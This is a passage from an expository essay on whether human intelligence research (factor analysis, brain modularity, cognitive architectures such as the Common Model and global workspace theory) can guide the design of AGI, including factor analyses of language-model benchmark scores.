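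An analyst then tries to account for these six correlations with fewer quantities. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the mixture of tests that captures the most variation among people, and then the mixture that captures the most of what remains. The analyst doesn't have to specify beforehand which tests belong together. Here an equal mixture of all four tests captures 70 per cent of the variation, and a contrast between the word tests and the spatial tests captures another 26 per cent. A psychologist would probably conclude that these people differ in a general ability and in their relative strength with words and shapes.

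Factor analysis proper also separates the variation that tests share from whatever is peculiar to one test. With a single factor, person $i$'s score on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average score on the test, $f_i$ is how far the person stands above or below average on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If the leftover terms are independent, the covariance of two tests (a correlation before anyone puts it on the scale from −1 to 1) is

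$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k) = \lambda_j \lambda_k \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The averages are missing, which does no harm when comparing people but matters a great deal when building a mind.

Everyone in the table scored 20 for recognising friends' faces. Scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything, so the analyst would discard the test. Yet recognising a friend in bad light, from the side and with a new haircut is a hard problem that took AI researchers decades to solve. If every healthy adult has a mechanism for it, that mechanism raises everyone's score by the same amount, so its effect is part of $\mu_j$ and it adds no factor. A machine without the mechanism would score close to zero.

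A harder test using strangers' faces would spread out people's scores and might well produce a factor. That factor would reflect how well people recognise faces, since all of them can do it to some extent. Similarly, memory appears in CHC theory because people differ in how much of yesterday they remember, but no group of healthy adults includes someone who starts every conversation with no memory of the previous one, as some language models do. Someone building an AGI therefore can't assume that a function is dispensable because factor analysts never found it.

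Patients with brain injuries can provide evidence of separate mechanisms that the scores of healthy people would not reveal. After certain injuries, people lose the ability to recognise familiar faces but can still recognise most objects, which is good evidence that face recognition relies on a separable mechanism.

### From a group to a single mind

Even a factor that appears in many studies may not correspond to anything inside a person. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden imagine Albert Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on an intelligence test. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, recalls addition and tries a few rules. He notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, two kinds of memory and insight, but not general intelligence. Psychologists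 need general intelligence only to explain why Einstein gets more questions right than John, an imaginary and less gifted test-taker.

Borsboom and colleagues think that saying Einstein would have done worse if he had been less intelligent only compares him with other people, because in the statistical model "less intelligent" just means "more like John". They contrast intelligence with height. Einstein in platform shoes could reach the same shelf as a taller man, so differences in height work the same way within one person as between two. Nobody had shown this for intelligence. John might fail a puzzle because he can't remember patterns, while his equally intelligent nephew Peter fails it because he can't imagine a shape rotating.

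They also cite simulations in which the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave each simulated person a different internal structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. When the researchers analysed the whole group at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently, although it was wrong for most of the individuals. A simple model can therefore fit a population well even when the people in it have quite different mental structures.

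As a remedy, Borsboom and colleagues propose testing the same person many times to see whether the same factors appear. They call a construct locally homogeneous if it has the same structure within every person as it has between people, as may be true of arousal or mood. Researchers can draw conclusions about processes and modules from differences between people only if the construct is locally homogeneous. Other constructs have different structures in different people, and a highly stable trait may play no role within a person. They found it "disturbing and slightly embarrassing for psychology" that nobody could say which kind of construct intelligence was.

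Naftali Weinberger objected to this argument in 2015, saying that if a factor causes anything, it must do so within individuals. Borsboom (2017) replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger had spelled out how strong the assumptions behind such models are. The disagreement changes little for a builder, because both views require looking inside the individual before treating a factor as a component.

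### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

People with large vocabularies also tend to be good at rotating shapes in their heads. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and hundreds of studies have since replicated the finding. A general factor, $g$, usually accounts for 40 or 50 per cent of the variation in scores on a diverse set of tests. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that a general factor follows mathematically when all the correlations are positive, so finding one adds nothing to the correlations themselves. The correlations still need explaining, and psychologists have several rival explanations.

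Evidence from brain damage and test scores counts against the simplest view, that each person has one general mental ability and uses it for everything. If that view were right, a builder should make one very good system instead of separate parts. But brain damage can ruin a person's spatial ability and spare the verbal, or the reverse, which shouldn't happen if both depend on the same ability. Kovacs and Conway add that scores on reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century.

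Defenders of $g$ can answer that the damage and the rising scores affect narrower abilities below the general one. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender, denied that $g$ was itself a mental process. He suggested that it reflected something that affects all mental processes, such as their speed. The condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, is a promising candidate, but it explains only about a tenth of the variation in $g$.

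Kovacs and Conway propose that no single ability is responsible. On their theory, every test uses some specialised processes, for words or for space, say, along with some executive ones that keep the goal in mind and suppress distractions. Different tests draw on overlapping sets of executive processes, so their scores go together. In the mathematical version, a person has to pass each domain's demands separately, and the chance of a right answer is the product

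$$P = P_{\text{executive}} \times P_{\text{spatial}} \times \cdots$$

A puzzle might require someone to remember a rule and rotate a shape. A person with a 50 per cent chance of remembering the rule and a 90 per cent chance of managing the rotation would solve it 45 per cent of the time. Perfect rotation would raise this only to 50 per cent. The same improvement would add nearly twice as much for someone who almost always remembers the rule. Executive processes, such as remembering the rule, therefore act as a bottleneck. When they are weak, they hide people's other strengths and make test scores correlate more closely. This would explain why $g$ accounts for more of the variation in some populations than in others.

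Experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan fit the idea. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and had to switch sides when a cue appeared. Many could repeat this instruction correctly before and after the task but did not follow it during the task. Nearly everyone with a reasoning score below the equivalent of IQ 85 made this error, and almost no one above 100 did.

Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) offered a developmental explanation called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child who reads better learns more words, and a child who knows more words reads better. They adapted an equation from ecology:

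$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of one ability, $a_i$ its growth rate, $K_i$ the level it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ the help it gets from ability $j$. Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_j M_{ij} x_j$. Suppose two abilities help each other by the same amount $m$, and their limits $K$ are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance. Their final levels then have a correlation of $2m/(1+m^2)$, which is about 0.55 when $m = 0.3$. The abilities therefore appear to share a common cause even though they don't.

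These accounts imply different priorities for someone building AGI. Under process overlap, it would be most valuable to improve the control processes that many tasks share, since a weakness there limits everything else. Under mutualism, engineers who trained abilities separately and joined them at the end would lose the improvement each ability could have given the others. Test scores alone won't show which account is right. Kovacs and Conway cite a proof that models with a general ability are statistically indistinguishable from models in which tests sample overlapping processes. Kovacs and Conway (2019) later warn that $g$ gives an "illusion of explanation", because a purely statistical summary is mistaken for a psychological cause.

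Evidence from brain damage makes a single all-purpose ability the least likely of these explanations, at least in a form that would help a builder. Burnell and colleagues seem to agree, since they cite process overlap theory when they say that the faculties they list overlap and build on one another. This overlap is a reason to expect trouble from a plan that gives each faculty to a separate team.

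### Disputes over the divisions themselves

Kovacs and Conway treat $g$ as an index, like socio-economic status, but think narrower abilities such as verbal and spatial ability are real. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom (2019), in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, are less confident about the broad abilities in CHC theory. They think the general factor accounts for most of what intelligence tests measure reliably, leaving little for the broad abilities to explain. Independent re-analyses of commercial tests have also tended to find fewer broad factors than the publishers report.

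Kevin McGrew and colleagues (2023) replied to criticism of this kind in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*. They analysed Woodcock-Johnson test scores from people aged 9 to 19, using a method that links tests directly and assumes no general factor. The tests still formed groups that matched the main CHC abilities, with working memory and the control of attention near the centre. McGrew and colleagues argued that the critics' preferred models are biased towards $g$ and so make the broad abilities look less useful than they are.

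The invented scores show that some of this dispute is about how to describe the same data. One analyst can attribute 70 per cent of the variation to a general ability and 26 per cent to the difference between words and shapes. Another can describe the same six correlations without a general ability, using a verbal ability and a spatial ability that have a correlation of about 0.5. Both analyses are valid, but a builder can't use either to determine whether to make one part or two.

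The evidence that executive functions are distinct is weaker. Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues gave people nine tasks and found three abilities: updating the contents of working memory, switching between tasks, and inhibiting a habitual response. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports that they measured each ability with three tasks, whose loadings ranged from 0.40 to 0.71. A loading of 0.40 means that the ability accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in that task. When researchers added a common executive factor to the model, updating and switching each still accounted for some variation that the common factor did not, but inhibition accounted for none.

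In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Justin Karr and colleagues (2018) tested how well models of executive function fit the data. They gathered 46 samples covering 9,756 people, then used 21 of the published correlation tables to simulate thousands of new samples and fitted seven competing models. No model fitted consistently. Among adults, the most successful model had a common factor with separate updating and switching factors, but it converged and met the usual standards of fit in only about 42 per cent of cases. Among children and adolescents, a single-factor model did best, at 32 to 36 per cent. Karr and colleagues suspected that journals had favoured well-fitting models from samples too small to support them.

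In *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023) combined earlier results and also found the three-part model inadequate. They prefer network models, in which tasks are connected directly. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* presents even the common factor as a measure of speed rather than control. Yet researchers still use the three-part division, which is the framework of *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions Across Adolescence and Established Adulthood*, a study from June 2026.

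Burnell and colleagues include inhibition among the executive functions. It is worth testing, but the evidence that people have a distinct ability for it is weak. A developer who built a separate component for inhibition would be relying on a division that psychologists can't reliably reproduce.

### What the brain adds

Brain research can get round a problem with test scores, because it can reveal a mechanism that everybody has. To say whether such a mechanism is a separate part, one first needs a standard for separateness. The best-known comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A typical module in Fodor's sense has nine features:

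- It handles one kind of input, such as speech.
- It operates automatically.
- It works fast.
- Other parts of the mind have little access to its intermediate steps.
- It can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows.
- Its outputs are fairly simple.
- It depends on particular neural circuits.
- It breaks down in characteristic ways.
- It develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

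Fodor did not require a module to have all nine features, but he thought the inability to draw on other knowledge was close to the essence of modularity. Visual illusions are the usual example. Two lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length, because that knowledge isn't available to the process that produces the impression.

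By Fodor's standard, only a few of the listed functions are good candidates for distinct parts. Recognising speech sounds and some parts of vision have most of the features of a module. Planning a holiday has almost none, because anything the planner knows could matter, such as a friend's allergy or a rail strike. Fodor denied that general thinking was modular. A builder can accept a looser standard and count any part that does its job largely on its own, but must still show that the part exists.

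There is good evidence that language is distinct from other mental functions. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues collected studies of people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language after a brain injury. Some of these people can still do arithmetic, solve logical puzzles, play chess and work out what somebody else believes. Brain scans of healthy people also show that the areas that respond strongly when someone reads a sentence hardly respond to mental arithmetic or a demanding memory task.

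Reasoning also seems to divide into distinct parts. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) summarize this research in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, listing one brain network for thinking about other minds, one for the physical world, and one that supports mathematics and logic. These boundaries don't match the lists. Hendrycks and colleagues group deduction with theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning, although the two draw on different networks, and they put mathematics, which shares a network with deduction, in a separate domain.

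Nearly every healthy brain has this broad organisation, according to Han and colleagues. Factor analysis of healthy adults could therefore miss it, which may be one reason the two kinds of evidence disagree. Because it is so widespread, the organisation may also be something intelligence requires. Some other common features of brains don't seem to be required. Most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain, but some use the right with no apparent disadvantage, and children who lose an entire half to surgery for epilepsy can develop close to normally.

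Another possible reason for specialised networks is that they save energy. The brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, and it uses less if it activates only a few cells for each task. If that were the only reason, a machine with a good power supply would not need the same divisions. Han and colleagues doubt that it is, partly because they found a similar separation inside language models, which have no such energy constraint.

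Comparisons of many brain-imaging studies provide evidence against the idea that each mental function has its own brain region. A typical region of the cortex is active in very different tasks, including language, movement, memory and mathematics. Michael Anderson argued in *Neural Reuse* (2010) that evolution tends to put existing circuits to new uses, and he concluded that mental functions differ mostly in which regions work together. If he is right, a builder who copied one region would reproduce parts of many functions without completing any of them.

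In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (2016), Russell Poldrack and Tal Yarkoni also question the names. Researchers usually start with a category such as working memory and look for the brain activity that accompanies it. Finding such activity doesn't show that the category is natural, because almost any task produces some pattern of activity. If the same region responds to pain, conflict and mental effort, its activity is also poor evidence of which one is occurring. Poldrack and Yarkoni want researchers to use large collections of brain data to test the categories and revise any that don't correspond to distinct patterns of activity.

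The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Brains differ in layout, so when researchers average many people's scans, neighbouring areas with different functions can blur into one that appears to do everything. Fedorenko and colleagues locate each person's language areas first and then test only those. With this method they found that Broca's area, long known as a speech centre, contains one part that responds to language and, beside it, another that responds to many kinds of difficult task. Some of the apparent reuse therefore probably comes from averaging, but the second part of Broca's area does serve many functions.

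A builder can reasonably conclude that language is separable from several kinds of reasoning, and that those kinds are at least partly separable from each other. Evidence from the brain gives much less support for treating planning, problem solving and inhibition as separate components. A function on a list can depend on several brain networks, each of which can also serve other functions.

### Whether AI systems divide along the same lines

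A machine's abilities might divide quite differently from a person's. To find out, researchers have applied factor analysis to leaderboards, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, call this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the best-known early study in 2024, covering 591 language models and 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that they sorted the tests into four broad human abilities. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found only one other factor. They preferred to call the result artificial general achievement, because the models' performance resembled acquired knowledge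 more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Later studies have found general factors that are at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, including several that imitate paid work. A standard statistical rule for choosing the number of factors again gave one.

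These percentages are higher than the 40 or 50 per cent typical of people, but they don't show that machines have a more unified intelligence. If people aged three to thirty took the same tests, the older ones would do better at everything. This would produce a large general factor, but much of it would reflect age. Kearns finds that the general factor in language models is largely a proxy for their size. Zhu finds that it is closely associated with release date among recent models, whose developers mostly keep their size secret. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. The drop is uncertain because its margin of error includes zero, but even on the adjusted scores the rule retained only one factor.

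The number of factors also depends on the analyst's choices. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, Andrew Conway and colleagues studied 29 models and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Burnell later led the Google DeepMind work on faculties, and Conway is one of the process overlap theorists. Maimon and colleagues used a more permissive rule for keeping factors and found eight among 60 models. Zhu extracted three factors as an experiment, although the rule for keeping factors did not support three. These factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark it had not yet taken slightly better than a plain average did, but the average already explained 77 per cent of the variation in the work benchmarks. With another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well, the average predicted better.

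*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A structure with six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, was the worst at reproducing the correlations between answers to different questions. The best overall had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A more flexible version, which let the separate factors correlate, fitted the original data more closely but predicted new answers much worse, a sign that it had fitted noise. However, the separate factors in the best structure belong to particular benchmarks, which are not themselves mental faculties. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, along with correlations it did not explain between tests of similar content, such as two sets of mathematics questions.

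Only Krakauer reports a division that can be compared at all closely with the human lists, and it doesn't match them. After removing the general factor from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short computer programs. Hendrycks's list puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain. For these models, the number of steps a problem needs may matter more than its subject.

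Krakauer also emphasises that most of the leftover correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. This negative average is a result of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation between five equally variable benchmarks to about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, although 19 models are very few. The evidence for the decline announced in the paper's title is weaker still. The general factor's share fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, but the later figure comes from four models.

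The abilities of AI systems thus show little sign so far of dividing along the lines of CHC theory, though the studies were poorly suited to detecting such a division. Most leaderboards test knowledge, mathematics, science and code, and contain almost nothing on attention, hearing or cooperation. Hardy and colleagues note that many of the entries are also near-copies, because people adapt a few base models and submit the results.

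Factor analysis misses any function on which all subjects score the same, whether they are people or machines. If none of the models on a leaderboard can remember last week's conversation, they all get the same score for it, and the missing function adds no factor. An analyst could therefore find one strong general ability across hundreds of models that all lack a function every child has.

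## Specifying how the functions work together

Even a correct list of a mind's parts would not be a design, because a mind also has to use its parts in some order. Suppose Nadia has a job interview in Leeds at eleven and reaches the platform as the 9:14 train is pulling out. She looks at the departure board, remembers that coaches leave from behind the station, works out when she would arrive, wonders how the interviewer will react, and makes a phone call.

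Burnell's ten faculties cover all of this. But the list doesn't specify what made Nadia give up the old plan, think of coaches rather than the hundreds of other things she knows about the station, or stop comparing routes and pick up the phone when she did. If she had phoned the interviewer before checking the times, she would have used the same faculties but promised something she couldn't do.

### Newell's missing control structure

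Psychologists met this problem long before anyone used the term AGI. Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, commented on a set of papers by leading experimenters. He admired nearly all of them but doubted that their findings would ever combine into a single account of the mind. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the way people recall the last items on a list better than the middle ones. He also listed 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as whether people have one memory store or two. Researchers hoped to settle these questions one at a time, as players do in 20 questions, but Newell thought the questions were only becoming less clear.

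Newell argued that one person can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on her goal and what she knows. An experimenter who averages over the methods gets "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". A researcher needs to know what Newell called the control structure to work out which method someone is using.

Newell explained the idea with the programming language FORTRAN. The language has operations such as adding, taking a sine and printing a result. Its control structure is the set of rules that determine which operation runs next, given the data so far. Someone who knows only the operations can't tell what a program can do, or how much time and memory it will need. Newell's main example from psychology was Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 model of memory. They described the memory stores in quantitative detail, but used a different control scheme for each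 task they wanted to explain.

Newell suggested three solutions. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental tasks. They could study one complex task, such as chess, from end to end. Or they could write a single program that reads the instructions for many small tasks and does them all, such as a program that takes a whole intelligence test. Hendrycks and colleagues now give AI systems something close to such a test, but to score them rather than to get a program whose control structure can be read, as Newell wanted.

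### Thinking that can draw on anything

Jerry Fodor gave a reason to expect the control structure of general thought to be especially hard to find. In *The Modularity of Mind*, he compared ordinary thinking with how scientists decide what to believe and identified two features they share. First, any fact may turn out to matter, even one like the remark Nadia's cousin made at Christmas about driving to Leeds on Tuesdays. Second, how well a belief is supported depends on everything else the person believes. For example, an explanation has more support if it makes the person's beliefs simpler overall.

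Fodor concluded that the more of a person's knowledge a mental process can draw on, the less anybody understands it. He half-jokingly called this the first law of the nonexistence of cognitive science.

The comparison with science probably makes the problem look harder than it is. Scientists can spend decades looking for a connection between two subjects, while Nadia has about a minute and may never think of her cousin. A builder therefore needs a shortcut that usually finds relevant facts, not a search through everything the machine knows. Large language models often bring in a relevant fact from an unrelated subject, so a machine can evidently do this. But Fodor complained that nobody could explain how it happens, and a developer who gets this ability by training a network still can't tell another developer the rule.

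The evidence that language is separable from reasoning raises the question of how the two share information. If Nadia hears that the next train is cancelled, her language system works out what the sentence means, and whatever she plans with has to receive that meaning. In Scientific American's 2024 article *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, the neuroscientist Anna Ivanova says that how information travels from the language system to the systems for logical or social reasoning is "still an open question".

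### The Common Model of Cognition

Some researchers have nevertheless written down whole control structures. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom (2017) compared three long-running cognitive architectures, ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, and described what they had in common. The result, now called the Common Model of Cognition, has five components:

- perception
- motor control
- working memory, which holds the current situation and goal
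- declarative long-term memory, which holds facts and experiences
- procedural long-term memory, which holds knowledge of what to do when

The Common Model's components run in parallel, but the model as a whole takes one deliberate step at a time. In each cycle, which lasts roughly 50 milliseconds in people, procedural memory compares its contents with those of working memory and selects a single act. The act may change the goal, start a movement or request something from declarative memory. The result arrives in working memory, and the next cycle begins. The model has no component for planning, and produces plans through long runs of these cycles. Much of this design descends from production systems, collections of if-then rules that were the only model of human control Newell knew of in 1973.

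In Nadia's case, perception puts the departing train into working memory. This triggers a rule that sets the goal of finding another way when the next step of a plan has become impossible. A second rule searches declarative memory for ways to get to Leeds and retrieves the coach. Further rules fetch the timetable, do the subtraction and compare the answer with eleven o'clock. This account improves on a list of faculties because a programmer could write it and watch it run.

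However, the programmer would have to supply much of the content. Laird and colleagues specify how the system selects among acts and how it can learn new rules from experience, but not which rules a person has. In their model, declarative memory favours items that match the request and that the person has used recently or often. That would work for a commuter who takes the coach every month. But if Nadia had noticed a coach stop only once, two years earlier, little in the model would bring up the memory when she needed it, which is Fodor's problem again.

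Laird and colleagues acknowledged that they had also left out emotion, mental imagery and metacognition, because there was no agreed account of them across the architectures they were comparing. The model therefore doesn't include Nadia's alarm on the platform, which probably contributes a lot to how quickly she drops the old plan, or her sense that she isn't sure about the coach times and should check them.

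Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned whether the agreement between architectures was good enough evidence for a standard model. Their doubt seems reasonable, because Laird and Rosenbloom both studied under Newell and Lebiere trained at the university where Newell taught, so their designs were not independent. The name "standard model", which Laird and colleagues first used, also invited comparison with particle physics. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) points out that a theory of the mind has no symmetry laws to make it predictive, and that researchers have not agreed on how much detail to use when listing the elements.

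### Looking for the Common Model in the brain

Brain scans offer a more independent test. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues matched each of the Common Model's five components to a brain region and translated its pathways into predictions about which regions influence which others. They then compared how well the model and six alternatives fitted scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. Three of the alternatives passed information up a hierarchy from perception to action, and the other three routed all of it through one central region. The Common Model fitted far better than any alternative, on each task and across all of them.

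Six is a small number of rivals. Five components allow twenty one-way connections between different components, and so more than a million ways to wire them together. Hake, Sibert and Stocco, in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, therefore worked in the other direction and inferred the wiring from the same people's scans. They used Granger causality, a method that counts region $x$ as influencing region $y$ if the past of $x$ helps to predict $y$ better than the past of $y$ does alone:

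$$y(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, y(t-1) + \beta_2\, x(t-1)$$

The inferred network agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, counting each region's influence on itself. The differences included direct paths from perception and action into long-term memory, which would let people store what they see and do without passing it through working memory. But the connections varied a good deal from task to task, and Hake and colleagues obtained a single architecture only by combining the tasks.

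A later study weakens the original result. In *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* (2025), Steffen and Sibert repeated the comparison on 100 people doing a task about social understanding, and the Common Model again outperformed the alternatives. They then tested whether the fitted model predicted each region's activity better than a flat line at that region's average. It did so for perception in 94 people, working memory in 54, motor control in 45, procedural memory in 9 and long-term memory in 5. The model beat the flat line in all five regions for only two people.

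Steffen and Sibert suggest that the scanner partly explains the weak result for procedural memory, because the region that stands for it lies deep in the brain, is small and gives a poor signal. The method also couldn't detect the role of a region that was essential to a task but equally active in every condition. Whatever the reason, the model's success rests mostly on three of its five parts, and procedural memory, which selects every act, is one of the two with hardly any support. The scans also provide evidence about the connections between the components, not about the cycle, so even a perfectly accurate map of those connections could leave out what Newell was asking for.

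### Competing for a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a different control structure in the 1980s, in which no component selects the next act for all the others. His global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness, but an engineer can use the scheme without deciding whether the machine would be conscious. The theory draws on earlier work in AI. In the 1950s Oliver Selfridge designed an image-recognition system whose modules, called demons, competed for attention. Newell compared such modules to mathematicians around a blackboard.

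As Scientific American describes the process, many specialised modules work independently most of the time, but about ten times a second they compete. Each module offers information with a strength that reflects its confidence. The strongest offer suppresses the rest, and its content enters a small shared store, the workspace, which sends it to every module. Each module then uses the content or ignores it, and the competition starts again. Practised tasks can run without this process, either inside one module or through direct links between modules that have learned to work together.

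On the platform, the sight of the departing train easily wins the competition. Once the other modules receive it, memory can bring up the coach, and social understanding can bring up the thought of an annoyed interviewer. This explains more naturally than the Common Model does how a worry can interrupt Nadia's arithmetic even though she has no rule for when to think about interviewers.

The theory is much vaguer about why the right thought should win. A worry about the interviewer could be strong enough to win every round, leaving Nadia fretting on the platform. The mathematicians Manuel and Lenore Blum added a mechanism in 2021 that stops modules from overstating their confidence, but a module can be correctly confident about something useless, such as the colour of the departing train. The basic scheme also doesn't specify when she has compared enough routes.

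### Translating between modules

Broadcasting also assumes that the modules can interpret what they receive. A visual module and a language module each represent the world in numbers, but their representations need not match. In the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux's version of the theory, long-range neurons learn to convert incoming signals into each module's own code. Dehaene told Scientific American that the workspace was "barely a theory" and that he hoped engineers would work out such details.

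VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, propose connecting sight, sound, language and movement with an idea from machine translation. A neural network represents each item as a point in a latent space, where similar items lie close together. In a network trained on English, "cat" is near "dog" and far from "machine". The corresponding words in a French network are arranged similarly because both languages describe the same world, so a program can align the two spaces by their shape, without a dictionary. They propose aligning the latent spaces for these functions in the same way, by training a shared space that translates between all of them.

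The main training signal is cycle consistency. If $f$ translates from code $A$ to code $B$ and $g$ translates back, a round trip should return the original, so training reduces

$$\lVert g(f(a)) - a \rVert^2 + \lVert f(g(b)) - b \rVert^2$$

This makes it possible to connect modules that have no matched examples, such as those for smells and video games. But it is not sufficient by itself, because if $f$ turns the image of a cat into the word "dog", and $g$ turns "dog" back into the image of a cat, the error is zero even though the translation is wrong. The shapes of the spaces help to avoid confusing a dog with a machine, but they help much less with a dog and a cat, because these two have nearly the same neighbours. VanRullen and Kanai therefore recommend adding matched examples wherever they exist, such as the sight of an animal together with its call. In a later experiment on images and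 text, Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and VanRullen found that a workspace trained this way needed four to seven times fewer matched examples than ordinary supervised training. So the translation problem looks solvable, at least for two kinds of input.

In their worked example, when the visual module recognises a tiger, the workspace immediately contains the word "tiger" and a plan for running away, each in the appropriate code. The system runs away only if its motor module is connected to the workspace at that moment, and speaks only if its speech module is.

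The current task produces a query, each module produces a key (both are lists of numbers), and the workspace connects the modules whose keys fit the query. Something very surprising has a master key that fits any query. The departing train would have one but the coach wouldn't, so the machine would need to have learned that a memory of a coach stop fits the query "get to Leeds by eleven". VanRullen and Kanai list several things that training could reward, including survival, accurate self-prediction and progress in learning, but leave the choice open. They also let the builder choose the modules, though they note that this choice determines what the whole system can do.

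### Testing the workspace theory

The case for copying the workspace would be stronger if brains clearly had one. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, from the Cogitate project. Supporters of the workspace theory and of its rival, integrated information theory, agreed beforehand on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither side collected and analysed the data. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters expect that network to be at the back of the brain.

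The 256 participants watched for occasional targets among faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and used electrodes already inside the skull in 34 patients. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about what the person sees. They also predicted that it would show a burst of activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears, since each event updates the workspace, and that it would briefly synchronise with the visual areas that handle the picture's category.

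The results were mixed. The researchers could tell faces from objects using activity in the prefrontal cortex, with about 70 per cent accuracy in the electrode data, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They could not reliably tell which way a face was pointing, although participants could plainly see it. When a picture appeared, 123 of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The agreed measure of synchrony supported neither theory, but a second measure found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas at about the predicted time. The rival theory also failed one of its main predictions, because areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible.

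*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, argues that weak equipment can't explain the missing second burst, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when each picture appeared. It also reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

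These results weaken the argument that a builder should choose a workspace because the brain uses one. They provide less evidence about whether the design would work in a machine. Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when the brain broadcasts information, and they accept that supporters could keep the computational idea and change where in the brain they locate it. The task also required very little coordination. Watching for a particular face is much simpler than replanning a journey, which is the kind of problem that requires a workspace according to the theory.

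### LeCun's configurator

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* brings back a coordinator. LeCun's machine has a perception module, a short-term memory and a world model that predicts the results of possible actions. An actor proposes actions, and a cost module rates their predicted results. The coordinator, called the configurator, receives information from all the other modules and adjusts them for the task at hand.

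The machine has two ways of acting. In the quick one, it goes straight from what it perceives to an action. In the slow one, it plans: the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up how bad they are. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, carries out the first action and starts again. The machine can also train its quick responses to imitate its successful plans, so that it can handle a recurring situation without planning each time.

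LeCun writes the cost of a predicted state $s$ as

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

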